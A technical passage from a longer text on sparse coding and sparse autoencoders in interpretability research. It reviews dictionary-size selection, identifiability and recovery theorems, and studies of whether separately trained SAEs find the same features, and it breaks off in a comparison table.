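To find the number of atoms, Berkes and colleagues started with more than they expected to need and let the method prune the extras. Each atom has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, whose width the method estimates from the data. If an atom adds too little to the fit, its prior narrows and pulls it towards zero, which narrows the prior further until the atom disappears. An SAE has no equivalent mechanism. Its lowest achievable loss never rises with dictionary size, because a larger dictionary can always copy a smaller one and leave the extra atoms unused.

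No single approximation to the marginal likelihood suited both questions.

- Variational Bayes replaces the true posterior over codes with a simpler distribution that has one peak. This gives a lower bound on the marginal likelihood and is fast enough for pruning. Under a very sparse prior, however, a data point can have several separate explanations, as the point (1, 1) did earlier. One peak cannot cover them all, so the bound is too pessimistic about sparse priors.
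- Annealed importance sampling draws samples from the prior and gradually deforms it into the posterior. It can handle several peaks and avoids this bias, but it is too slow to use for pruning.

Berkes and colleagues therefore used variational Bayes to choose the number of atoms at each level of sparseness, and sampling to compare the levels. They tested this combination on two-dimensional data from three sources with α = 2.5. Starting from seven atoms, pruning kept the correct three at every assumed level of sparseness except the most extreme, where it kept five. Sampling favoured values of α close to the true one, while variational Bayes favoured priors that were too Gaussian.

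For the photographs, the sampled marginal likelihood rose as the prior became sparser (lower α) and was highest at α = 2.09. Under that prior, half of all coefficients lie within about 0.17 standard deviations of zero, compared with 0.49 for a Laplace prior and 0.67 for a Gaussian. The variational estimate had the opposite trend over much of the range and would have picked an α of about 5, so the choice of approximation could have reversed the conclusion.

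The best dictionaries were surprisingly small. The image patches had 36 dimensions after preprocessing, and pruning left between 1 and 1.3 times as many atoms, or about 36 to 47. Excessive pruning is unlikely to explain this, because the method correctly recovered dictionaries up to twice overcomplete when Berkes and colleagues tested it on artificial data generated from dictionaries learned on images. They concluded that highly overcomplete models with a Student-t prior may well be overfitting. In an abstract on the same work, they noted that V1 has 100 to 300 times as many neurons as the relay that feeds it, and that linear sparse coding is not enough to explain this.

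SAE dictionaries often have eight or more atoms per dimension. If that result held generally, most of those atoms could be products of the chosen dictionary size and not correspond to separate factors. But Berkes and colleagues cautioned that another prior might give a different answer. At low α, the Student-t prior puts a little probability on very large coefficients that real images may never produce.

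The shape of the prior affects how large the learned dictionary becomes. Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge (2012), in *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler*, gave each atom a flexible prior built from ten Gaussians and learned its shape from the data. The learned priors resembled the spike at zero described earlier, and the dictionaries grew to three or four times overcomplete. With a fixed Laplace prior, which corresponds to the L1 penalty, the same method produced a dictionary that was barely overcomplete. This suggests that images can support a larger dictionary, but only with a prior that has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Laplace.

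Most of the extra atoms in larger dictionaries improved the fit only slightly. On 8 by 8 patches, the log-likelihood was 1.25 bits per pixel for a dictionary with one atom per dimension, 1.36 with two and 1.39 with four. Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, used nearly ten times as many atoms as dimensions and found new kinds of atoms in addition to the usual Gabor shapes. These atoms allowed a lower L1 norm at the same accuracy, but a larger dictionary can do that even if the extra atoms match no real factors. Denoising, a more independent test, improved only modestly.

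### Contrast and occlusion

The sparse priors compared so far all assume independent coefficients. Models that drop this assumption fit images better, including some that are much simpler.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, studied independent component analysis (ICA), which is sparse coding without noise and with as many atoms as dimensions. ICA also finds oriented edges in photographs. As a baseline, they removed the correlations between pairs of pixels and then chose directions at random, which gives filters with no particular orientation. ICA removed only about 3% more redundancy than this baseline. A two-parameter model with no edges, in which the probability of a filtered patch depends on its magnitude but not its direction, fitted significantly better than ICA.

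Contrast explains much of this. Coefficients tend to be small together in low-contrast patches, such as fog, and large together in high-contrast patches, such as sunlit leaves. A factorial prior cannot represent this dependence. Zoran and Weiss (2012), in *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, fitted a mixture of just two Gaussians to image patches. The two Gaussians had nearly the same patterns of variation and differed mainly in overall strength, so they essentially represented low and high contrast. This mixture beat ICA, and a mixture of 200 Gaussians also beat a sparse coding model with twice as many atoms as dimensions.

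Occlusion breaks another assumption of sparse coding, that atoms add together. When one object stands in front of another, its pixels replace those behind it. Some of the rarer Gaussians in Zoran and Weiss's mixture had most of their variation on one side of an edge, as if each side belonged to a different surface. Zoran and Weiss reproduced this with a simple simulation in which a patch contains either one texture or two textures separated by a straight line.

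Good atoms are therefore weak evidence that the sparse prior fits natural images. Sparse coding finds edges that exist in photographs, but a model with no edge features can describe the data better.

### Edges are not objects

Even if we set these problems aside and count natural images as a success for the sparse prior, the factors it recovers are not the concepts people use to describe a scene. We can label an atom after the fact, perhaps as "a diagonal edge near the top left", but people describing a photograph of a forest would mention trees rather than list such edges.

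Part of the reason is that each patch covers about a thousandth of a photograph, which is too small for most whole objects. Larger patches would not help, because "tree" is not a direction in pixel space. Moving a tree a few pixels to the side changes which pixels are dark, and adding two pictures of trees does not give a picture with more tree in it. So the second link in the argument, that factors correspond to directions, fails for objects in raw pixels even if it holds for edges. A trained network might still represent "tree" as a direction in a later layer, so this does not rule out SAEs finding concepts. Pixels also carry no information about how people divide up the world, unlike, say, human judgements of similarity.

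The resemblance to V1 suggests only that edges are useful to a visual system. V1 is an early stage of vision, and Olshausen and Field left the more complex responses of later stages as an open problem. Barlow had suggested in 1961 that the brain might remove redundancy in stages, with later stages representing more complex features.

People cannot always name a feature, even when it is complex and matters a great deal to an animal. Frogs turn towards small moving objects and snap at them, and Barlow pointed out that no human category adequately describes what makes a frog snap.

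## When does sparsity determine a unique dictionary?

If several dictionaries fit the data equally well under a sparse prior, we cannot know which factors produced the data, however good the fit. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data and assumptions together allow only one answer. We treat dictionaries that differ only in the order or scale of their atoms as the same answer, because we can always reorder the atoms, or double an atom's length and halve its coefficients, without changing the reconstruction.

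### Rotations and Gaussian priors

Reconstruction alone rules out very little. For a dictionary D, a code z and any invertible matrix R,

Dz = (DR⁻¹)(Rz)

The dictionary DR⁻¹ with the code Rz therefore reconstructs every data point exactly as well as the original. When R is a rotation, each new coefficient is a mixture of the old ones, and this mixing can't be detected from the reconstruction error.

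A Gaussian prior doesn't make the dictionary unique. If two coefficients are independent Gaussians with the same variance, their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, which rotation leaves unchanged. The rotated coefficients are then also independent Gaussians with the same variance. The distribution of the data depends on the dictionary only through the covariance, which is proportional to DDᵀ. A rotated dictionary has the same covariance, so more data would make the covariance estimate more precise without distinguishing between the two dictionaries.

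Non-Gaussian factors break this symmetry. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the data determine the factors' directions if the factors are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and there are as many factors as dimensions. Independent component analysis (ICA) builds on this result by looking for directions that make the coefficients as independent as possible. Rotated non-Gaussian coefficients can still be uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, so the rotation can be detected. Sparse factors are non-Gaussian, but Comon's theorem applies equally to other non-Gaussian factors.

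### When sparsity favours the wrong axes

In the earlier "cat" and "car" example, only one of two perpendicular factors was active, and turning the axes by 45 degrees raised the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. Smaller turns also raise it, so the L1 penalty selects the true axes.

Suppose instead that two independent factors each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. The data points are the four corners of a square, and in the original axes every code has an L1 norm of 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes them run through the corners, so each data point needs only one coefficient, of size 1.414. The L1 and L0 penalties therefore both select the wrong axes.

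More data would not correct this mistake, because the same four corners, with the same frequencies, also arise if the diagonals are the real factors, exactly one is active at a time, and its sign is random. We need an assumption to choose between the two accounts. Assuming independence leads to the original factors, since the diagonal coefficients are dependent (when one is zero, the other is not), whereas assuming sparsity leads to the diagonals. The same conflict arises with kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian, 1 for the plus-or-minus-one factors and 2 for the diagonal coefficients. A method that maximises kurtosis therefore selects the diagonals, while one that looks for the kurtosis farthest from the Gaussian value selects the original factors.

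We can also work out how sparse the factors must be in this example. Let each factor be active with probability p, and equal to +1 or −1 when active.

- On the true axes, the average L1 norm is 2p.
- On the diagonals, every data point other than (0, 0) has an L1 norm of 1.414. A share 2p − p² of the data points are of this kind, so the average is 1.414 × (2p − p²).

The true axes have the lower average L1 norm whenever p is below about 0.59, and angles in between are never the best. So moderate sparsity is enough for two perpendicular factors. The sizes of the active coefficients also matter. If they were Gaussian, the true axes would have the lowest average for every p below 1, because points with both factors active would have the same average L1 norm at every angle, and only points with one active factor would affect which angle is best.

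### Uniqueness theorems for overcomplete dictionaries

Comon's theorem requires as many factors as dimensions, but SAEs usually have many more atoms than dimensions. The classical theorems for overcomplete dictionaries assume exact sparsity instead of independence. They require every data point to be a combination of at most k of m atoms in n dimensions, without noise.

The dictionary must also satisfy the spark condition, which requires that different codes with at most k active atoms produce different data points. The difference between two such codes has up to 2k non-zero entries, so the condition is equivalent to every set of 2k atoms being linearly independent. This is possible only if k is at most half of n. The earlier red, green and blue directions satisfy the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because red equals minus green minus blue. We could decode two colours at once only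 because amounts of colour cannot be negative, which the spark condition doesn't take into account.

The stricter restricted isometry condition requires every combination of a few atoms to have nearly the length it would have if those atoms were perpendicular. Substantially different sparse codes then produce clearly separated data points, which matters when there is noise. Hillar and Sommer (2011) explain in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that random dictionaries can meet such conditions when n is at least C × k log(m/k), for some constant C. Superposition by itself therefore does not prevent uniqueness. With 4,096 atoms and 41 active at a time, k log(m/k) is about 189, so the 512 dimensions that Bricken and colleagues worked with would be enough if C were below about 2.7.

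Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved an early uniqueness theorem in 2006. They compared the true dictionary with any rival that reconstructs the same data, and assumed that:

- both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition;
- every code, true or rival, uses exactly k atoms;
- each possible set of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 data points, for the true codes and for the rival ones;
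- the codes have no coincidental alignments, so that k + 1 codes with the same active atoms span k dimensions and k + 1 codes with different active atoms span k + 1.

The rival must then be the true dictionary, up to order and scale. The weakness of this result is that it requires assumptions about the rival, which in practice is whatever the learning algorithm returns. Hillar and Sommer removed most of those assumptions. They require only that the rival have the same number of atoms as the true dictionary and that each of its codes use at most k of them. If the true dictionary and codes meet their conditions, any algorithm that reconstructs the data perfectly within those limits has found the true factors. The proof has three main steps.

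1. Data points that use the same k atoms all lie in the subspace those atoms span, such as a plane when k = 2.
2. If there are enough data points for each set of atoms, some k of them must also share their active atoms in the rival dictionary. The rival's atoms then span the same subspace.
3. Subspaces that have one atom in common intersect along it. If one plane contains "French" and "legal" and another contains "French" and "medical", they meet in the "French" line, so the rival must have an atom on that line.

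The theorem needs so many combinations because the third step relies on intersections between planes. If "French" only appeared with "legal", we would have just one plane, and any two directions in it would fit the data equally well.

For a given dictionary, k + 1 random data points for every possible set of k atoms are enough to guarantee uniqueness. With 4,096 atoms, that is about 25 million data points for k = 2 and 46 billion for k = 3, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. For k = 41 the number is around 10¹⁰⁰. Hillar and Sommer's construction of a single set of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition needs even more. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments with moderate compression seem to need less. But a guarantee that requires every combination of factors to appear in the data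 can't apply to language, where most combinations never occur.

The theorem also assumes that we know the number of atoms. An alternative dictionary with more atoms could have a separate atom for each frequent combination. For a language model, nobody knows the right number, and researchers typically choose the size of an SAE based on how much compute they have.

A unique dictionary can still have atoms that look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers multiplied patches of natural photographs by a random matrix that halved their dimension, then ran sparse coding on the result. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches revealed the familiar edge-like patterns, so the codes were right even though the atoms were unreadable. Similarly, language-model researchers can't interpret a direction in activation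 space by looking at it, so they interpret a feature from the texts that activate it.

### Finding the dictionary with L1

A dictionary may be unique and still be very hard to find. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) asked the more practical question of whether the true dictionary is at least a local minimum when we minimise the L1 norm of the codes while reconstructing the data exactly. If it is, any small change to the atoms raises the total L1 norm, and an algorithm that starts close enough will converge to the true dictionary.

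They assumed that each coefficient is non-zero with probability p, in which case its value is Gaussian. This is a version of the spike-at-zero prior, and it allows occasional data points with many active factors. They also restricted the proof to bases, which have as many atoms as dimensions. With plenty of data, the true basis is a local minimum if

μ < 1 − p

For each atom, we take its dot products with all the other atoms and compute the length of the resulting vector. The largest of these lengths is μ. Sparser factors allow more overlap between atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular, μ is zero and any p below 1 satisfies the condition.

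The number of data points needed grows only like m log m, because the data no longer have to contain every combination. For 512 atoms, m log m is about 3,200, times a constant that depends on p and μ. That is very little data by the standards of SAE training. More than 512 data points are needed in any case, to rule out a trivial solution with one atom per data point.

However, the guarantee is only local. In the plus-or-minus-one example, the true axes are still a local minimum when p is 0.8, but the diagonals have a lower L1 norm. An algorithm with a random start could end up at either. Gribonval and Schnass found no such false minima in two-dimensional simulations with Gaussian values. For 1,000 data points with p = 0.7, the only minima were the true basis and the same basis with its atoms swapped. They left overcomplete dictionaries and noisy data to future work, so their theorem does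 not cover a typical SAE.

They also didn't use a Laplace prior because Laplace coefficients are never exactly zero. Without exact zeros, the minimum may be close to the true dictionary but cannot be exactly there, however many data points we draw. Exact zeros create a kink in the L1 norm at the true dictionary, which keeps the minimum there. So L1 again does better on data from a spike prior than on data from the Laplace prior it corresponds to.

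### Why the model has to be linear

All of these results assume that each factor is a direction and that each data point is a weighted sum of those directions. Without that assumption, even a correct prior over the factors is not enough to identify them. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved this in 2019 for disentanglement, which aims to learn a representation in which each coordinate tracks one factor of variation, such as the position or colour of an object in an image.

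Suppose there are two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. We can construct a false set of factors as follows.

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate these Gaussian values, which leaves them independent and Gaussian.
4. Convert the results back to percentiles, and then to the original distributions.

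The false factors are independent and have exactly the same distributions as the true ones, but each is a mixture of several true factors. Because the construction is reversible, a generator can recover the true factors from the false ones and then produce the data as before. The two models assign the same probability to every possible dataset, so unlabelled data cannot distinguish them. The construction can use any of infinitely many rotations. It works for Laplace factors as well as Gaussian ones, so a sparse prior does not rule out the false factors.

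Sparse linear models avoid this non-identifiability because their generator must be linear. Converting a Laplace variable into a Gaussian one requires a nonlinear transformation, which a weighted sum of atoms cannot undo. The only false factors left are linear mixtures of the true ones, and non-Gaussianity or exact sparsity can rule these out. Most of the identifying power therefore comes from the likelihood, which requires factors to combine additively, and not from the prior alone. For language models, this means the argument depends heavily on its second link, that the network encodes factors as directions.

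### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Since 2025, several groups have tried to prove that an SAE itself, with its one-pass encoder, recovers the true factors. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that each activation is a noiseless sum of directions, weighted by factors that are independent, equally common and never negative. They also assume that no two directions have a positive dot product. Their simplified SAE has no offsets or L1 penalty and uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder.

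Under these assumptions, they show that the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss as the probability that a factor is inactive approaches 1. In this limit, nearly every activation that contains any factor contains only one, and the SAE recovers that factor exactly, as the earlier readout did with any single colour.

When several factors are active, the same SAE makes two kinds of errors:

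- Feature shrinking: Suppose the second and third of three factors have opposite directions, and the true amounts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The strongest factor now looks weaker than the first.
- Feature vanishing: With three directions 120 degrees apart, as for red, green and blue, the amounts 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the code (0.3, 0, 0). Two of the three factors disappear.

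The encoder causes only part of the second error. Equal amounts of the three colours cancel, so the activation is the same as for 0.4 of red and 0.2 of green, and no method could recover the 0.3 of blue. But a search for the sparsest non-negative code would at least have returned the red and green.

Cui and colleagues also state that, in the limit of extreme sparsity, the true directions are the only solution when the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are factors. This claim is too strong without a sparsity penalty. Suppose four factors point right, left, up and down in a plane, which satisfies their condition on dot products. An SAE with its four atoms along the diagonals can also reconstruct these factors perfectly. The activation (1, 0) gives a reading of 0.71 on each of the two right-hand diagonals, and adding those two atoms, each scaled by 0.71, returns (1, 0). Yet each atom responds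 to two unrelated factors. An L1 penalty would favour the true atoms, as it did for "cat" and "car". TopK would rule out the diagonal atoms with k = 1 but not with k = 2.

Language model activations probably don't meet these conditions. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can avoid positive dot products with one another, so 512 dimensions allow at most 1,024. A network with eight factors per dimension would exceed this limit. However, Cui and colleagues note that TopK and JumpReLU can tolerate some positive dot products. In their synthetic test, with 200 factors in 20 dimensions, each atom responded to fewer true factors as the factors became sparser, so the tendency seems to hold outside the theorem's conditions.

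Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several factors to be active at once. They don't assume that the factors are independent or that we know how many there are. Their conditions for identifiability are:

- each activation is a non-negative combination of at most s factors, where s stays fixed as the total number of factors grows;
- a factor has a reasonably large coefficient, on average, when it is present;
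- any two directions are nearly perpendicular;
- no two factors occur together too often. Of all the activations that contain one factor, the share that also contain any particular other factor must be far below 1/√N, where N is the number of factors.

If these conditions hold, the smallest dictionary is unique up to a small error. Any other dictionary that fits the data and satisfies the same conditions either matches it or splits some of its atoms into several. The result allows for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, but we can't use it to determine whether a given SAE feature would split further in a larger dictionary.

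The theorem on training concerns a method called bias adaptation, which adjusts each neuron's offset so that it fires at a chosen frequency. The version in the proof is simpler. It fixes one negative offset for all neurons, draws the true directions at random from a Gaussian, and makes the SAE's output so small that the neurons do not influence each other. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Among a very large number of random neurons, at least one happens to point somewhat towards each factor and much less towards the others.
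2. Because of its negative offset, this neuron fires mostly on activations that contain its factor.
3. Each training step moves the neuron towards the activations on which it fires. Their other factors differ and largely average out, so the neuron turns towards the factor they share.
4. After a fixed number of steps, some neuron is almost perfectly aligned with each factor.

The first step of the proof requires about a million neurons per factor if three equally strong factors are active at a time and each neuron fires on 1% of activations. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, where neurons do influence each other, three or fewer per factor were enough. Their explanation is that once a neuron has learned a factor, subtracting its output from the target stops other neurons from learning the same one.

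This method seems to break down near the limit on how often factors can occur together. In a simulation with 256 factors in 48 dimensions, three of them active at a time, recovery dropped sharply as the co-occurrence share approached 1/√256, or about 6%. The limit falls as the number of factors grows, and for 4,096 factors it is 1.6%. Surely more than 1.6% of texts about Paris also concern France, so language very likely exceeds the limit for many pairs of concepts.

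Two other conditions also look doubtful. The first is that only a few factors are active at once. When Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, a TopK SAE needed 300 active atoms per token to roughly match the reconstruction loss of their own method. The number of active atoms need not equal the number of active factors, but 300 is far more than the three in the simulations. The second is the training theorem's requirement that all factors be about equally common. In simulations where half the factors were rarer than the other half, recovery under basic bias adaptation dropped significantly once the rarer factors appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A variant that gives different groups of neurons different target frequencies still found many factors rarer than this, but the proof doesn't cover that variant.

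*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) applies one analysis to SAEs, to transcoders, which predict the output of part of a network from its input, and to crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers together. It again models the data as a noiseless sum of directions with sparse, non-negative coefficients. For very sparse factors, it approximates the loss by a sum of terms, one for each factor appearing alone. This approximate loss is zero if each factor is reconstructed correctly on its own, and many dictionaries can achieve that.

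In a small synthetic example with four true directions, the loss fell almost to zero although the learned directions did not line up with the true ones. This is the same kind of failure as the diagonal atoms above, and here too the basic objective has no L1 penalty. The result therefore shows that low reconstruction loss is poor evidence of recovery, but not that an L1 penalty would fail to select the true directions.

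Training can also get stuck before it reaches zero loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular factors and two neurons. The first neuron fires on both factors and reconstructs each as their average, (0.5, 0.5), while the second never fires. The loss is 1 in their units, although a solution with zero loss exists. Changing only the decoder cannot lower this loss, and neither can changing only the encoder if the second neuron stays off. The first neuron is polysemantic and the second is dead, both familiar problems in real SAEs. This could help explain why it is useful to restart dead neurons during training, as Bricken and colleagues did.

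The approximation behind this analysis requires far sparser activations than SAEs usually suggest. It is stated for N factors that are each active with probability at most 1/N, so on average at most one factor is active per input. When that average is one, the bound on the approximation error is as large as the largest possible reconstruction error, so the bound is useful only when the average is well below one. The SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 used about 40 atoms per token.

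As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some of the learned features to directions the researcher already knows. It improved recovery on synthetic data and on real networks. But the extra information has to come from outside the sparse prior, and researchers know few directions in a network that nobody understands yet.

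## Do different training runs find the same features?

If the data and the sparse prior determine the dictionary, separately trained SAEs should find the same atoms. We can test this on a language model without knowing its true factors. We change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random starting weights, the number of atoms or the training text, and count how many atoms reappear.

For different training runs to find the same features, the objective must have a single best dictionary and training must find it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that, under these conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it, as the total amount of data grows. If two runs disagree, the objective may have more than one best dictionary, or training may have failed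 to find the best one.

### Different random seeds

The order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing up their atoms. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which for atoms of length one is their dot product. Many studies count a pair as a match when its cosine is at least 0.7. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach that value, but the threshold is lenient. If the directions for "cat" and "car" are orthogonal, an even mixture of the two has a cosine of 0.71 with "cat" and would count as a match for it.

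*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found its training runs robust to two different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

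Different training runs shared only 42% of their features. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 atoms on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

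Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often each feature reappears. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

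Although the unstable atoms differed between runs, they occupied similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 synthetic factors in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the factors in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Twenty directions in one plane violate the spark condition, so more training cannot identify the right sparse code. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

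### Archetypal SAEs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found similar instability in image models. Across four runs on the model DINOv2, the average cosine between paired atoms was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.71 for L1-trained ones. To reduce this instability, they proposed the archetypal SAE, in which every atom must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Using all the data points would take too much computation, so they used 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version, which lets atoms deviate slightly from these averages, raised the average cosine to 0.93 and reconstructed activations about as well as TopK.

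Some of this agreement may come from initialization, because their published code starts each atom at a cluster centre, and runs that share the same centres would start from the same place. Fel and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which the correct answers were known. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and measured how accurately the best single feature detected each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% and TopK 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK features were not very informative.

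In Bayesian terms, the archetypal constraint is a prior on the dictionary, while the sparsity penalty is a prior only on the codes. The success of the archetypal constraint suggests that sparsity alone leaves much of the dictionary undetermined.

### Different dictionary sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives the "right" features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

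Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by moving atoms into it from a larger SAE. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 atoms, 657 had no close match in a 768-atom SAE. One of these fired on "make sure". Adding such atoms to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed.

A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the atoms of a first, to test whether those atoms can be broken down further. One meta-SAE with 2,304 atoms was trained on the 49,152 atoms of a large SAE, and it represented each as a combination of about four of its own. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of such parts, it picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time.

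A sparse decomposition is weak evidence on its own, and the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms it decomposed. But the meta-SAE's own atoms resembled those of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. This suggests that many atoms in large dictionaries are partly built from simpler ones that smaller dictionaries already contain.

### The atomic theory

Small dictionaries are incomplete, as we would expect if a network had a fixed set of factors too large to fit in them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) turn this idea into a theory by postulating that every representation is an exact sum of at most K out of M fixed atoms, with non-negative coefficients. They also assume a version of the restricted isometry condition, under which no combination of up to 2K atoms nearly cancels out.

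Their first theorem compares the true dictionary with any rival that also reconstructs every representation exactly. It assumes that every set of K factors occurs together somewhere, in amounts that vary freely. Then:

- No rival can get by with fewer than K atoms on every input.
- A rival with the same M and K is the true dictionary in a different order.
- A rival with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K atoms on some input.

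The classical uniqueness theorems cover alternatives with the same M and K. The result for smaller alternatives is new, and its proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Because the amounts vary freely, the rival can reproduce every combination of K true atoms only if some set of k rival atoms spans all of them, where k is the most it ever uses.
2. Each true atom is therefore a combination of certain rival atoms. Any K true atoms together involve at most k rival atoms, while any group of up to 2K true atoms involves at least as many rival atoms as there are in the group.
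3. If k is less than 2K, a counting argument extends this last fact to groups of any size. The M true atoms then involve at least M rival atoms, so the rival cannot be smaller.

The theorem does not rule out other dictionaries that have more than M atoms and use K or more at a time. It also depends heavily on the amounts varying freely. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes, where nine atoms such as "blue square" need only one active coefficient per input, while separate colour and shape atoms need two. The theorem doesn't cover this example because blue and red never occur together and a blue square always contains the same amounts of "blue" and "square". Some concepts in language may behave the same way.

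Real SAEs are usually too small to hold every factor and never reconstruct perfectly. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It assumes that the dictionary has m atoms, uses the correct K, and has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that, for any two factors, each often occurs without the other. The dictionary then recovers every factor whose prevalence, the share of inputs on which it is active, exceeds a constant times the tail mass. The tail mass is the combined prevalence of all factors except the m most common. A dictionary holding those m factors would have an error of at most roughly the tail mass, so a dictionary that missed a factor much more common than that would have too large a loss to be near-optimal.

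This guarantee is weak. If the prevalence of the i-th most common factor is proportional to 1/i² and the constant is 1, the guarantee covers 64 factors in a dictionary of 4,096 atoms and 362 in one of 131,072. If prevalence is proportional to 1/i, as word frequencies roughly are, and there are ten times as many factors as atoms, the guarantee covers none. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the factors in simulations, and they think the bound can be improved.

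### Three tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that common factors found by a small SAE will also appear in every larger one. In SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73% of the atoms for the Gemini embedding model and 69% of those for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. At 32,768 atoms, the figures fell to 49% and 39%. Much of this loss may come from the seed rather than the size, because only 54% of the atoms in the 32,768-atom Gemini SAE had a match in an SAE of the same size with a different seed.

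It also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts share the factors common to both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five mixtures of texts, including one with Wikipedia-based datasets and one without. For each pair of SAEs, between 26% and 59% of atoms matched, though some of the mixtures overlapped. At most 15% of principal components matched, with a median of 1%. This comparison helps rule out the explanation that the atoms matched only because the datasets were alike.

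The third prediction is that sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both broad features and their narrower versions. One test used words starting with "a". In a 512-atom Gemini SAE, a single feature fired on 88 to 99% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 atoms, the broad feature fired on only 24 to 39% of them, because narrower features fired instead. At 131,072 atoms, a feature again fired on 93 to 98%.

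Peng and colleagues also raised the number of active atoms from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest, which confounds the comparison. When they used 128 throughout, the dip in the broad feature disappeared. They conclude that too strict a limit on active atoms may be the main cause of feature splitting. If so, a larger dictionary alone might not bring back a lost feature.

They describe the atoms of small dictionaries as "molecules", meaning mixtures of true atoms. In the 4,096-atom Gemini SAE, one feature fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had a separate feature for each. But this analysis treats the largest SAE's atoms as the true ones, so it can't show that they are unmixed.

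### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures, ranging from the average of each atom's best cosine to the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used. More optimistic results often use a looser measure. For example, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that high consistency is attainable, citing an average cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. That average does not mean that 80% of the features matched.

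The following results all compare SAEs that differ only in their seed:

| Source | Representations | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 atoms | Share matched on both atom and encoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 atoms | Share matched on both atom and encoder | 30% |
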